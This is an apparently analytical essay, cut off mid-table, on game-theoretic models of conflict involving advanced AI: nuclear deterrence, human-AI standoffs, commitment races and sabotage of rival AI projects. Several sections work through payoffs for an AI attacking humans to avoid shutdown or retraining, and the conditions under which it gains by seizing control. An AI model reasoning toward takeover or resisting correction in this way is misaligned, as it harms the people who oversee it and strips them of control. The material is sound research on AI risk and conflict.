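When *t* is very high or very low, fear of the rival attacking doesn't affect a side's best choice. If *t* is above 10, attacking is best whatever the rival does, and the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. If *t* is below −9, holding is best even if the rival is certain to attack.

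### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling imagined a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to shoot.

The illustrative game shows how a small danger can grow in this way. Suppose two states face each other. Each is one of three kinds, which differ only in what they gain by attacking, and neither knows the other's kind.

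| Share of states | *t* without retaliation | Limit | *t* with retaliation | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12 | Always attacks | 3 | 0.37 |
| 15% | 9 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.53 |
| 75% | 6 | 0.21 | −3 | 0.68 |

Without retaliation, the first kind attacks for gain, so every state faces at least a 10% chance of attack. That exceeds the second kind's limit of 5%, so those states attack out of fear. The chance of attack rises to 25%, which exceeds the third kind's limit, so every state attacks, although nine in ten would have preferred peace.

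If states can retaliate, even the greediest one in ten, which would otherwise attack a peaceful rival, prefer to leave it alone, so the process cannot start. Both sides attacking is still an equilibrium, since a state that is sure its rival will attack does better by attacking too. Which of the two equilibria rivals will reach is a separate problem.

### Would advanced AI undermine nuclear retaliation?

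If AI let a country find and disable its enemy's nuclear weapons, the enemy could no longer retaliate with a second strike. Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* that whether this happens matters more than who builds AGI first. As long as nuclear retaliation remains possible, the winner of the race cannot dictate terms to a nuclear power. If AGI makes retaliation impossible, the world becomes much more dangerous whoever wins.

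Aschenbrenner has claimed that superintelligence would end nuclear deterrence by using better sensors to locate the weapons and billions of tiny drones to disable them. Goldstein and Salib are unsure. Nuclear weapons use old, simple technology and are not networked, so an AI system can't hack them directly. The United States also spreads its weapons across land-based missiles, bombers and submarines. Submarines can hide hundreds of feet down, and even a very intelligent system can't recover engine noise that the sea has scrambled. The systems that transmit launch orders may be easier targets.

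A disarming strike has to be almost perfect. If a country has ten submarines at sea and its enemy has a 90% chance of finding each one, the chance of finding all ten is only about 35%, assuming the searches are independent. A flaw in a communication system that all ten rely on would be much more dangerous, because exploiting it once could cut off the whole fleet.

However, even an unreliable ability to disarm a rival weakens deterrence. In the illustrative game, if a successful disarming strike is worth 12 and a failed one −3, a 35% chance of success gives *t* an average of about 2.2. The attacker still prefers peace, but its limit falls from 0.68 to 0.41.

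If only one state could reliably disarm the other, its *t* would be 12 and it would attack. The weaker state would get −20 if it waited and −14 if it struck first while it still had weapons, so it would strike first even though peace was the outcome it most preferred.

A government that saw this coming would presumably try to protect its arsenal, and Goldstein and Salib list several ways to do so. In the United States, as far as the public knows, only the president can order a launch, so an assassination could delay retaliation. The country could authorise more people to launch. It could also build a "dead hand", a system that launches automatically unless someone regularly sends it a coded message. A weaker state could threaten to set off a hidden stockpile on its own soil and cause a nuclear winter, which no missile defence could prevent.

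These measures would restore the second strike, but they would also make an accidental or unauthorised launch more likely. In the illustrative game, an unprovoked attack leaves the victim 30 points worse off than peace, so a 1% yearly chance of accidental launch would mean an average loss of 0.3 points a year. Deterrence might justify that loss, but both states would face it every year.

The reply to Aschenbrenner is stronger for submarines than for command systems, and nobody can test either claim until such an AI exists. The reply also applies only to threats grave enough to make nuclear retaliation credible. Goldstein and Salib point out that American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine. A country with AGI might win a series of such wars without ever giving a nuclear rival a good enough reason to fire.

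### Humans and an AI system as the players

The same two authors have also applied the theory to conflict between people and AI. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, consider an AI system whose goals differ from those people want it to have. It is strong enough to have some chance of escaping human control but not strong enough to be sure of winning. Humans attack by shutting the system down, retraining it or taking total control of it. The AI attacks by doing anything that would permanently stop humans from pursuing their own goals. The alternative, which the paper calls "ignore", is to hold. The AI's payoff comes first:

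| | Humans hold | Humans attack |
|---|---|---|
| **AI holds** | 3000, 3000 | 0, 5000 |
| **AI attacks** | 5000, 0 | 1000, 1000 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, like the illustrative game with *t* above 10.

Salib and Goldstein base these payoffs partly on the law, which treats an AI system as its owner's property. A company whose system shares 40% of its goals would gain by replacing it with one that shares 80%, and the police and government would help if the system resisted. The company would get the benefit, but everyone would bear the risk of retaliation. The law also cannot deter the AI with punishment, because the AI already expects people to shut it down.

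The result depends on a successful attack being worth more than peace. If the winner would be left without people to repair its machines, or without the AI that ran its economy, attacking a side that holds might be worth only 2500. The game would then be an assurance game, in which each side holds if it thinks the chance of attack is below one in three. Salib and Goldstein accept that an assurance game or Chicken might be the right model. They chose the Prisoner's Dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape. The Prisoner's Dilemma is therefore a good test of a remedy, but a weaker basis for their claim that conflict is the likely default.

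### Could rights for AI systems keep the peace?

One possible remedy is to give AI systems a right not to be deleted or reprogrammed. Humans could still make an AI work almost entirely for them, but the law would limit how badly they treated it. In the paper's example, when an AI with this right obeys, it gets 1500 instead of 0, and humans get 3500 instead of 5000. The AI does better by obeying than by fighting, which gives it 1000, and humans do better by exploiting an obedient AI than by leaving it alone, which gives them 3000.

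This peace lasts only while humans exploit the AI. If they left it alone, it could get 5000 by attacking. The peace is also fragile. Humans have to transfer more than 1000 to the AI to make obedience worthwhile for it, but less than 2000 to make exploitation worthwhile for themselves. If a lone attack were worth 3999 instead of 5000, no transfer would satisfy both conditions. The AI would also have reason to expect humans to take the right away later, since every point it gains is a point they lose.

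Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damage. A contract between humans and AIs not to destroy each other would be worthless, because no court would survive to enforce it, but ordinary contracts could work. For example, an AI might agree to design a vaccine in return for computing power, and a court could make either side pay if it broke the agreement.

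Each trade gives both sides 3, and they can keep trading for as long as neither attacks. After 1,667 trades, each has earned 5001, more than the 5000 it could have had by attacking at the start. The new game looks like this:

| | Humans trade | Humans attack |
|---|---|---|
| **AI trades** | More than 5000 each | 0, 5000 |
| **AI attacks** | 5000, 0 | 1000, 1000 |

Trade turns the Prisoner's Dilemma into an assurance game. Both sides attacking remains an equilibrium, because a side that expects an attack still gets 1000 by attacking and 0 by holding back. If the trade is worth 5001, a 0.1% chance of attack is enough to make a side strike first. That threshold rises to 50% if the trade is worth 6000 and to 91% if it is worth 15,000. The rights can make peace possible, but how safe that peace is depends on how much trade both sides expect.

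The incentive to hold back today depends on future trade, not past profits. If each trade has a 0.1% chance of being the last, future trade is worth only 3/0.001 = 3000 on average, and attacking is the better choice. Future trade is worth more than 5000, the amount needed to deter an attack, only if that chance is below 0.06%. More trades cannot always make up for players valuing later gains less than earlier ones, though Salib and Goldstein suggest they generally will. If the value of each trade is 0.1% less than that of the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3000. These figures are schematic, and larger trades would help, but the relationship has to be both valuable and durable.

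How long peace between people and AIs lasts depends on whether people remain useful. Salib and Goldstein describe an AI whose only goal is to find prime numbers. Even if it could repair its computers better than any human, it might hire humans to do so and save its limited computing power for mathematics. This is comparative advantage, the reason a lawyer may hire an accountant who is slower at tax returns than she is. The AI would lose this reason to trade if it were short of energy instead of computing power, because people need energy to live and the AI would do better to seize the power supply and let them starve.

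Evidence about people gives the proposal some support. Salib and Goldstein cite research that found less religious violence today in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a history of trading. In an experiment, Israelis who were given Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. But these groups could not expect to remove the other side permanently and take everything it had, which is the temptation in the AI game.

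### What a two-player, single-round game leaves out

Humans are not one player, since a company might refuse to shut down an AI that kept it ahead of its competitors, and an AI might find allies in one country against another. Salib and Goldstein reply that theorists often treat a whole nation as one player, and that copies of an AI with the same goals might also act as one. They also think the first AGI might discourage investment in others, but that is harder to believe when several companies are close to building one.

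With only one round, every attack is also total, whether it means retraining an AI or destroying it. The paper's reason is that a partial attack would leave the victim able to regroup and strike back, so each side has to aim for complete victory. This could be true of a mature AGI that is already fighting for its survival. But developers can usually restrict, test or retrain a system in small steps, and what they learn from one step can change the next. A game with one irreversible choice can't show whether trust would grow or collapse over those steps.

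Salib and Goldstein mention in a footnote that humans begin with far more resources, which might make the AI's payoffs differ from those in the symmetrical table. If an AI got only 2000 by attacking humans who held, it would prefer to hold as well. But humans would still get 5000 by attacking it, so they would attack and the AI would fight back. Making an AI less dangerous doesn't bring peace in this game unless humans also have a reason not to attack it.

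### A formula for confrontation

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, tries to work out when an AI would gain by seizing control. The AI earns 1 for each period in which it operates, and in each period humans shut it down with probability *s*. It values a reward in the next period at γ times the same reward now, so the closer γ is to 1, the more it cares about the future. It can also pay a cost, *C*, to take over, after which nobody can shut it down. Its two options are worth:

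Complying: 1 / (1 − γ(1 − *s*))

Taking over: γ / (1 − γ) − *C*

The AI's confrontation incentive, Δ, is the value of taking over minus the value of complying. If γ is 0.99 and *s* is 1%, complying is worth about 50.25 and taking over is worth 99 − *C*, so the AI gains by taking over if *C* is below 48.75. If γ is 0.9 and *s* is 10%, *C* has to be below about 3.74.

According to Saklakov's criterion, peace can be stable only if Δ is negative. If Δ is zero or positive, humans expect betrayal and try to shut the AI down first, and the AI, expecting this, fights. The criterion assumes that each side knows the other's incentives, but the paper warns that Δ may be impossible to calculate for a complex system.

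The model assumes that a takeover always succeeds. If it could fail, and failure meant permanent shutdown, the AI in the first example would need a 51% chance of success even if *C* were 0, and a 61% chance if *C* were 10. An AI that is only moderately powerful might never reach those odds.

Another assumption is that the chance of shutdown stays the same whatever the two sides do. If humans never shut the AI down, *s* is 0 and Δ is −1 − *C*, which is always negative. An AI that humans fully trusted would therefore have no reason to attack, and peace would always be an equilibrium. The criterion rules out peace only because it keeps the risk of shutdown above zero even when humans have chosen to trust. This has some justification, since companies routinely retire old software.

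The reciprocal fear returns once *s*, the chance of shutdown in each period, can change. With γ at 0.99 and *C* at 20, the AI complies as long as *s* is below about 0.27%. If humans worry about a takeover and raise *s* to 1%, they give the AI a motive to attempt one.

Other omissions make the model too optimistic. The AI's reward per period is the same before and after a takeover, so its only reason to seize control is to avoid being shut down. If control raised its reward from 1 to 1.2, an AI with γ at 0.99 would gain by attacking whenever the cost was below 18.8, even if nobody would ever shut it down. Salib and Goldstein's table includes this motive, since a successful attacker gets 5000 instead of 3000. Saklakov also shows that an aligned AI never attacks, but only by assigning it an enormous cost for attacking. This describes the kind of AI people would want without explaining how to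 build it.

### When one AI system can attack another

If two AI systems arrive at different times, the first may be able to disable the second before it can protect itself. In a draft paper, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein call their model of this the Lag-Attack-Defense model. Attack time is how long an AI needs to plan and carry out an attack once it is free to act and capable enough. Defence time is how long it needs to protect itself. Lag is how far the second AI is behind the first. The first AI wins if

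attack time < lag + defence time

Both AIs take the same time to become capable, so that time doesn't matter. But the second AI starts later, so defending has to be faster than attacking by enough to make up for the lag.

Nobody knows these times, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein replace them with probability distributions. In one example, the average attack time is 30 units of time, the average lag is 15 and the average defence time is 3. The second AI is therefore ready at 18 on average, 12 units before the first AI can attack. The standard deviations are 3 for attack time and lag and 1 for defence time, so the standard deviation of the gap is about 4.4. The first AI wins only if the gap falls almost three standard deviations below its average, and the chance of that is about 0.3%. If the average lag were 60 and the average attack time 6, the first AI would be almost certain to win.

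Drawing on cybersecurity research, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively expect attacks to be faster than defences. They cite Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, who describe a pattern in which attackers do better when both sides invest little and defenders may do better when both invest a lot. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and each side finds one at random. There is only a 1% chance that the defender has fixed the flaw the attacker found. If the defender instead finds 95 flaws, that chance rises to 95%. It is therefore uncertain whether very capable AI systems would favour attackers or defenders.

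An AI that could win an attack may still be deterred by what it would lose if the attack failed. If the first AI has a 90% chance of success, it will hold back only if it would lose more than nine times as much from failure as it would gain from victory. In the simplest version of the model, failure carries no penalty, because a successful defence blocks the attack without punishing the attacker. A second strike or the loss of valuable trade would add one.

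Uncertainty about who is ahead can also restrain an attacker. The second AI can win only if attack time plus lag is less than defence time. Suppose attack time is 10, defence time is 8 and lag is 6. The first AI wins because its attack time of 10 is less than defence time plus lag, which is 14. The second can't win because attack time plus lag is 16, which is more than the defence time of 8. An AI that doesn't know whether it is first or second has a 50% chance of being able to win, and may itself be under attack before it is ready. Having more rivals has a similar effect. An AI with a 90% chance of defeating each of five others has a 59% chance of defeating them all, if the outcomes are independent.

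This benefit of ignorance also depends on the assumption that the two AIs can't make a deal. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein defend it by pointing out that the leader could accept a concession and attack later anyway, though they allow that large gains from trade might give the leader a reason to keep its word. They also warn against applying the model to a conflict between AI and humanity, which would be more like a conventional war, in which the lag has no obvious meaning.

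Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively think that humanity would be safer if several AI systems survived a fight between them than if only one did. If one AI in ten shares human values, a single winner has a 10% chance of sharing them, whereas a large population would probably include some that do and could protect people. But people might die in wars between the survivors. The argument also requires that the systems don't all fail in the same way. If every developer used the same flawed training method, there might be no friendly AI among the survivors, however many there were.

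## Backdown games: who concedes when neither wants a fight

An attack that would ruin both sides can still be useful as a threat. In a backdown game, each side wants the other to give way but would rather give way than fight. Two governments might each demand that the other halt its AI project, or two AI systems might claim the same computing power. A side that is sure its rival will stand firm does best to concede, so each side gains by convincing the other that it will never yield. This differs from a mutual destruction game, where a side that is sure its rival will attack does best to attack too.

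The simplest backdown game is Chicken. This example multiplies the Center on Long-Term Risk's Chicken payoffs by ten:

| | B stands firm | B concedes |
|---|---|---|
| **A stands firm** | −100, −100 | 10, −10 |
| **A concedes** | −10, 10 | 0, 0 |

Like any game of Chicken, this one has two equilibria in which one side stands firm and the other concedes. The side that concedes dislikes the result, but it would be 90 points worse off if it stood firm too.

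In a third equilibrium, both sides choose at random. If B stands firm with probability *q*, A averages 10(1 − *q*) − 100*q* by standing firm and −10*q* by conceding. The two averages are equal when *q* is 0.1, so the chance of a fight is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Each side gets −1 on average. Both would do better if both always conceded, but then either could gain 10 by standing firm.

### Does a worse disaster make a fight less likely?

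If a fight costs *D* instead of 100, the same calculation gives *q* = 10/*D*.

| Cost of a fight to each side | Chance that each stands firm | Chance of a fight | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.01 | −1 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | −0.1 |

Suppose the harm from a disaster rises to 1,000 while B still stands firm 10% of the time. A would get −91 on average by standing firm and −1 by conceding, so it would always concede. But if both sides always conceded, standing firm would again be the better choice. The two choices do equally well on average only when each side stands firm 1% of the time. The disaster is then ten times worse but a hundred times less likely, so the average harm falls to a tenth of what it was.

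This is an argument for making war as terrible as possible only if each side correctly estimates how often the other stands firm. If a fight has a cost of 1,000 and each side thinks there is only a 0.5% chance that the other will stand firm, both stand firm and the fight is certain.

The random equilibrium also gives an odd result when one side has more to lose. If A would lose 1,000 in a fight and B only 100, B has to stand firm 1% of the time to keep A undecided, while A still stands firm 10% of the time. A then wins about eleven times as often as B, despite having more to lose. Few people would expect that, and unequal stakes may instead help settle which side yields.

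The argument fails altogether if one side can bind itself first. Suppose A destroys its ability to concede, and B sees this before choosing. B then loses 10 if it concedes and *D* if it stands firm, so it concedes, and A gains 10 whether *D* is 100 or 1,000. A worse disaster makes a side less willing to gamble that its rival will yield, but it also makes that side more certain to yield once it sees that its rival is committed.

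### When a rival believes the threat

Governments can rarely remove their own ability to back down, so their threats depend on what others think they would do. Slantchev's lecture notes, *National Security Strategy* (2014), treat credible threats and promises as the basic building block of theories about the use of force. Frank Zagare and Marc Kilgour's *Perfect Deterrence* (2000) builds a theory of deterrence on credible threats. Its title refers to Selten's perfect equilibrium, which rules out threats that nobody would carry out.

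In their theory, some defenders would rather fight than concede, and the challenger doesn't know which kind it faces. A defender's threat is credible to the extent that the challenger thinks the defender would rather fight. Suppose A is considering whether to demand that B stop its AI project. If A makes no demand, each side gets 0. If A makes the demand and B concedes, A gains 10, but if they fight, each side loses 100. Most governments in B's position would lose only 10 by conceding, so they would concede. A few value the project so highly that they would lose 200 by conceding, so they would fight. If A thinks B is one of these few with probability *c*, its average payoff from the demand is 10(1 − *c*) − 100*c*. This is negative if *c* is above about 9%, so B can deter A even if B would probably concede.

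Now suppose each side would lose 1,000 in a fight. A 1% chance of a fight would be enough to deter A, but no version of B would fight, because even the most determined would rather lose 200 than 1,000. B's threat is therefore no longer credible, and A can make its demand safely.

Zagare and Kilgour therefore rejected the view that deterrence always becomes more stable as war becomes more destructive. The threat has to hurt the challenger, but beyond a certain point, more destruction doesn't strengthen deterrence. They also stressed that deterrence depends on how satisfied the challenger is with the status quo. If A loses 5 under the status quo, it will make the demand unless *c* is above about 14%.

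A state's threat to cut off a rival's supply of AI chips might deter better than a threat of nuclear war, because the state might actually carry it out. A threat of sabotage could be credible for the same reason, but it would stop an AI project only if the victim, perhaps the United States, backed down instead of escalating.

### Threats that leave something to chance

A side that would never choose to fight can still threaten to raise the chance of a fight that neither side chooses. Schelling called this "the threat that leaves something to chance". History News Network's *Nuclear Deterrence and Things Left to Chance* recounts his example of two climbers arguing while roped together at the edge of a crevasse. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, since both would die. But one can move closer to the edge, where either might slip, and the other may give in to end the danger.

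Another History News Network article describes two people on a cliff and suggests that a threat to take a 60% chance of falling might be credible. The threat's credibility depends on the stakes. Suppose a side in the illustrative game can run a risk *r* of a fight and will win if the fight doesn't happen. Its average payoff is 10 − 110*r*, compared with −10 for conceding, so it would accept a risk of up to 20/110, or about 18%. It would accept 60% only if the payoffs were about 43 for winning and −43 for conceding. If the payoff for a fight were −1,000 instead of −100, it would accept a risk of at most about 2%.

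The political scientist Robert Powell turned this idea into formal models of nuclear brinkmanship, published in 1988 and 1990. Two states take turns choosing whether to quit and lose the dispute, or stay in and raise the risk of a disaster that both would suffer. Each state knows its own resolve, meaning how much risk it would run to win, but can only guess the other's.

Suppose each step towards the brink carries a 5% chance of disaster. An ordinary state has the payoffs in the table, while a determined state gains 30 by winning and loses 30 by conceding. If a state plans to take one more step and then concede, that step benefits it only if the chance that its rival quits in response is above about 24% for an ordinary state, or 6% for a determined one.

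This gives an ordinary state a reason to bluff. Suppose that 20% of states are determined and always take another step, and that ordinary states do so half the time. (These rates are assumptions, whereas Powell worked out how often states would bluff.) As A keeps going, B becomes more convinced that A is determined:

| Steps A has taken | Chance that A is determined | Chance that A will quit next |
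|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 3 | 67% | 17% |
| 5 | 89% | 6% |

If B is ordinary, it answers A's first two steps and quits after A's third. By then, the two sides have taken five steps and run a 23% risk of disaster. If B is determined, it quits after A's fifth step, when the chance that A will quit next has fallen just below the minimum B needs to continue. Even then, A may be ordinary, so the side with more resolve doesn't always win.

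Making the disaster worse changes the size of the steps more than it changes the contest itself. If a fight means a loss of 1,000, an ordinary state would never take a step that carried a 5% risk of one. But it would take a step with a 0.5% risk if it thought its rival had a 25% chance of quitting, which is almost the same chance as when the disaster was less severe.

A race to build AI could work in a similar way if each month of hurried development added to the risk that someone would lose control of a system. But in Tan's model of the AI race, unlike in Powell's standoff, a side that quits is still exposed to the disaster, so it has less reason to quit.

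### Commitment races

AI systems might be much better than governments at removing their own ability to back down. A system could alter its own code, or build a successor that cannot give in, and then let its rival inspect the result. *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argues that this would create pressure to commit as early as possible.

His argument concerns agents that choose only by expected consequences and ignore how a situation arose. Such agents are "bullies", because they will threaten anyone likely to give in, and "cowards", because they give in to credible threats even when doing so rewards a bully. Concern for their reputation may restrain them when the stakes are low, but not always when the stakes are high. Among such agents, whoever commits first can dictate terms to the rest. The order depends on which agent learns of the other's commitment before making its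 own, not on when each commitment was made.

If two agents each commit before learning what the other has done, they may be unable to avoid a fight. Suppose A thinks that if it waits, B will certainly commit first and A will lose 10. A will then commit immediately if it thinks the chance that B has already committed without its knowledge is below 18%, the same limit as before. If A thought that B would concede unless already committed, the limit would be only 10%, so fear of losing the race makes A accept nearly twice the risk of a fight.

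Even agents that mean to be fair can end up in conflict. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each resolve to punish bullies, but disagree about what counts as bullying. One thinks a fair bargain maximises the product of the two sides' gains (the Nash solution). The other thinks each side should get the same fraction of the most it could hope for (the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution). Suppose the two systems, A and B, have to divide 100 computers, and A can use them all but B can use only 50. The Nash solution gives them 50 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives A about 67 and B about 33, which is two-thirds of what each could use. If B insists on the Nash solution and A on the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, they demand 117 computers between them and go to war, each convinced that the other is a bully.

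One objection is that an intelligent system would see the disaster coming. Kokotajlo replies that the advantage of committing early pushes agents to commit before they have thought it through. Another objection is that people rarely get into costly fights over threats. He answers that AI systems could bind themselves more easily and credibly than people can, and might have less to fear from retaliation and care less about their reputation. He is not certain that the problem is serious. His case is strongest for a single dispute with very high stakes, and weaker for systems that deal with each other every day.

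*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a LessWrong post from April 2025, argued that a superintelligence could resist such pressure by not simulating its rival until it had made its own commitment. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in this argument, but still thought the proposal could keep a small clash between commitments from becoming a disaster. A reader's comment on *A high-level model of AI bargaining* describes a version of this idea. If both sides insist on 51% of a prize, each destroys part of the other's share by a fixed rule, and each ends up with 47%. Under the same rule, each would keep only 20% if both insisted on 60%, and nothing if both insisted on two-thirds.

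Openness between rivals can help prevent dangerous commitments, but it can also encourage them. The Center on Long-Term Risk notes that a country watching its rival closely may discover a doomsday device before the device is finished. But in a game of chicken, a driver has more reason to throw away the steering wheel if the other driver can see it happen. Monitoring is therefore most useful when it reveals a commitment early enough for the other side to stop it.

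### Why a clever system might not look first

If both sides can see each other's commitments, one could avoid a conflict by checking the other's commitment before making its own. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, a plan of work for the Center on Long-Term Risk, describes how this could fail. Two AI systems can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource, but each takes time to verify what the other has done, so both may lock in the demand before either discovers that the two are incompatible.

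*A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, June 2026) models AI systems that can choose not to learn about each other. Each system eventually commits to a program, a rule for what to demand and what to do if bargaining fails. The rule can depend on the other system's program. For example, A's rule might be to demand everything if it can prove that B would give in, and otherwise to accept no less than half. Before settling on a program, each system can make partial commitments, think for longer, improve its ability to bind itself, or open and close the channels through which it learns about the other. Bargaining begins once each knows the other's program.

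DiGiovanni's *Taboo “equilibrium”* uses this model to explain why B might refuse to look at A's program. A can add a clause that demands more if B looked first, since an agent that looks probably plans to adapt to what it finds. If B would certainly lose 10 by looking, it does better to stand firm without looking, as long as it thinks the chance that A has done the same is below 18%. B could instead write a program that lowers its demand whenever the two demands clash, but A could exploit that program in the same way.

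The two systems might also hope they think alike enough that each would make the same fair demand. DiGiovanni doubts they can rely on this, because two systems could share a theory of rational choice and still frame the dispute differently or notice different evidence.

He therefore does not assume that AI systems will reach an equilibrium. Each may instead choose its best response to a mistaken guess about the other. A system could study how its rival behaved in earlier disputes, but those may have had lower stakes, and the rival may have changed its mind since. King's College London's *Shall we play a game* describes such a mistake in a simulated nuclear crisis, where the language model Gemini expected a conventional attack shortly before its opponent destroyed it with nuclear weapons.

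DiGiovanni doesn't claim that collisions are inevitable. His model leaves out private information, threats that are only partly credible, and reputations among more than two agents. Leaving out reputations probably makes it more attractive to refuse to look than it would be among many systems, because a system known for making blind demands might find few partners.

### Making a clash less costly

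The agenda proposes reducing the harm from a clash without the parties first having to agree on what is fair. It relies on safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how parties bargain that leave none of them worse off, whatever strategies they began with. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2022) introduced the concept.

One example is a simulated war. Suppose two countries, A and B, both claim territory worth 100. A has a 60% chance of winning a war, which would cost each side 30. On average, A would get 30 from the war and B would get 10. If they instead let a simulator they both trust pick the winner with the same odds, A gets 60 on average and B gets 40. This works only if they agree on the odds and the loser hands over the territory.

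A surrogate goal diverts a threat towards something harmless. Suppose B threatens to wreck A's data centre unless A gives up some computing power. A could design its negotiating system to dislike some other event, such as B switching off its own computers for a day, slightly more than the loss of the data centre. If B would lose a little less by carrying out the new threat, B will prefer to make that one.

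Suppose A refuses one threat in ten, and that when B carries out the original threat, A loses 100 and B loses 20. The average loss per threat is then 10 for A and 2 for B. If B instead loses 19 by switching off its computers, its average loss falls to 1.9, and A loses nothing it originally cared about. B still gets its way nine times in ten. But B would return to the old threats if A's system refused the new ones more often, so B needs some way to verify how the system will respond.

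In conditional renegotiation, both sides keep their original demands but agree on a less destructive outcome if bargaining fails. DiGiovanni imagines two AI systems bargaining over the values of a successor. A demands a 50% share, while B demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if A refuses. Each adds a clause saying that if the other has a similar clause and their demands still clash, both will attempt a takeover without any doomsday device. The clause takes effect only if their proposals match, and the result is still a violent struggle.

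*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) showed when each side would want such a clause. The paper studied programs that can read each other's code, and assumed that neither side expects the other to punish it for being willing to renegotiate. Under these and similar assumptions, each side does at least as well by agreeing to fall back to its worst efficient outcome. An outcome is efficient if nobody can do better without someone else doing worse. In the illustrative game, a side's worst efficient outcome is to concede while the other stands firm. So with this fallback, if both programs stood firm, each side would get at least −10 instead of −100.

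However, making a clash less harmful can also make it more common. If both sides know that they will each get −10 if both stand firm, standing firm is never worse than conceding, and it is better if the rival concedes. Both then stand firm every time and get −10, which is worse than the −1 they averaged when a clash would have been terrible. If each still stood firm only 10% of the time, the less harmful clash would improve their average from −1 to −0.1.

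The remedy therefore needs a way to stop the sides from raising their demands. The agenda describes two possible conditions. The first is that a side must demand the same amount whether or not its rival takes part in the remedy. The second, stricter condition is that it must demand what it would have demanded if it had known the rival would refuse. A system that always demands 60%, but would have demanded only 50% if it had expected a refusal, meets the first condition and fails the second. DiGiovanni leaves open whether the stricter condition is necessary.

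The two sides may also disagree about which improvement to adopt, and that would recreate the original dispute. According to a summary on the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page, a later post adds that refusing to take part might signal aggressiveness. The 2024 result addresses some of these problems, but it assumes that the sides commit independently and can verify exactly how the other's program would have responded to different commitments. No existing AI system is known to be able to do this.

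DiGiovanni also worries that developers could rule out these remedies by accident. A company might forbid its AI to change its values without human approval. If a war then killed everyone who could approve the change, the AI could not adopt a surrogate goal. He suggests an exception that lets the AI adopt one when it cannot reach any humans, and thinks this would add very little risk. But a system with bad intentions could use the exception as an excuse to change its values, and would have a reason to cut off contact with humans.

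## Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI project

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a way for states to stop a race for superintelligence before anyone wins it. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, the threat of sabotage would discourage any state from trying to dominate the others through AI. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI.

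### Who threatens whom, and with what

Any rival able to reach the data centres of a state with a leading AI project could threaten to sabotage that project. Hendrycks and colleagues think rivals would have a reason to act whether or not the leader could control its system, because a leader in control of a superintelligence could dominate everyone else, and one that lost control would put everyone in danger.

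The possible attacks form an escalation ladder. At the bottom, a state spies on a project or secretly degrades its training runs, the long computations that produce a new AI system. Open cyberattacks come next, and physical attacks on data centres are the last resort.

The main red line is what the paper calls an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research without human involvement and each generation builds the next. Using AI to assist human researchers, as developers already do, does not count.

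Hendrycks and his co-authors also propose measures to make the standoff safer. States would tell each other which projects they would attack and how they would escalate. They would build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and learn to distinguish threatening projects from ordinary commercial services. They would avoid fortifying their projects in ways that a rival might see as a drastic escalation. Under MAIM, each state leaves its most ambitious AI projects exposed, whereas nuclear powers protect the weapons they would use to retaliate. In time, inspections could replace some spying.

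Proposals to use force to limit AI predate MAIM. *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites a 2023 *Time* article in which Eliezer Yudkowsky called for an international ban on frontier AI development, with the signatories prepared to bomb a data centre that broke it. MAIM in its simplest form needs no treaty, because each state decides for itself when to attack.

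### A prediction and a recommendation

The proposal contains both a prediction and a recommendation. The prediction is that states can already cripple each other's AI projects and will do so if they feel threatened enough. The recommendation is that they should preserve and organise this vulnerability. In April 2025, Wildeford and Delaney complained in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that the paper blurred the two. In a comment under their essay, a defender of the paper accepted that it could have been clearer.

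Most of the evidence for the prediction concerns hardware and buildings. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, that frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings so large and hot that developers can't easily put them underground. Security at most AI companies is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

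These facts don't show that the vulnerability is desirable. A government could accept them all and still conclude that it should fortify its data centres as fast as possible. Justifying the recommendation requires comparing it with that policy and others.

### Race, sabotage, retaliate

The threat can be modelled as a sequence of three decisions. The leader races or holds back. If it races and the rival finds out, the rival sabotages the project or concedes. If the rival sabotages it, the leader retaliates or backs down.

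The numbers in this illustration are invented. The leader gets 100 if its race succeeds, −50 if sabotage stops it and 40 if it holds back. The rival detects a race with probability *d*, and its sabotage works with probability *s*. If the rival is sure to act on what it finds, the leader's average payoff from racing is

100 − 150 × *d* × *s*

Racing is worth less than 40 if *d* × *s* is greater than 0.4. With an 80% chance of detection and a 60% chance of success, the product is 0.48 and racing is worth 28, so the leader holds back. If the chance of detection falls to 60%, racing is worth 46, so the leader races.

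The rival also has to want to carry out its threat. Let *L* be its loss if it concedes, *W* the cost of a war and *e* the probability that sabotage leads to one. The rival sabotages the project only if

*s* × *L* > *e* × *W*

If *L* is 100, *W* is 1,000 and *s* is 60%, the rival will accept a risk of war of up to 6%. Deterrence needs both conditions to hold:

| Detection | Success | Risk of war | Does the rival sabotage a race it detects? | Does the leader race? |
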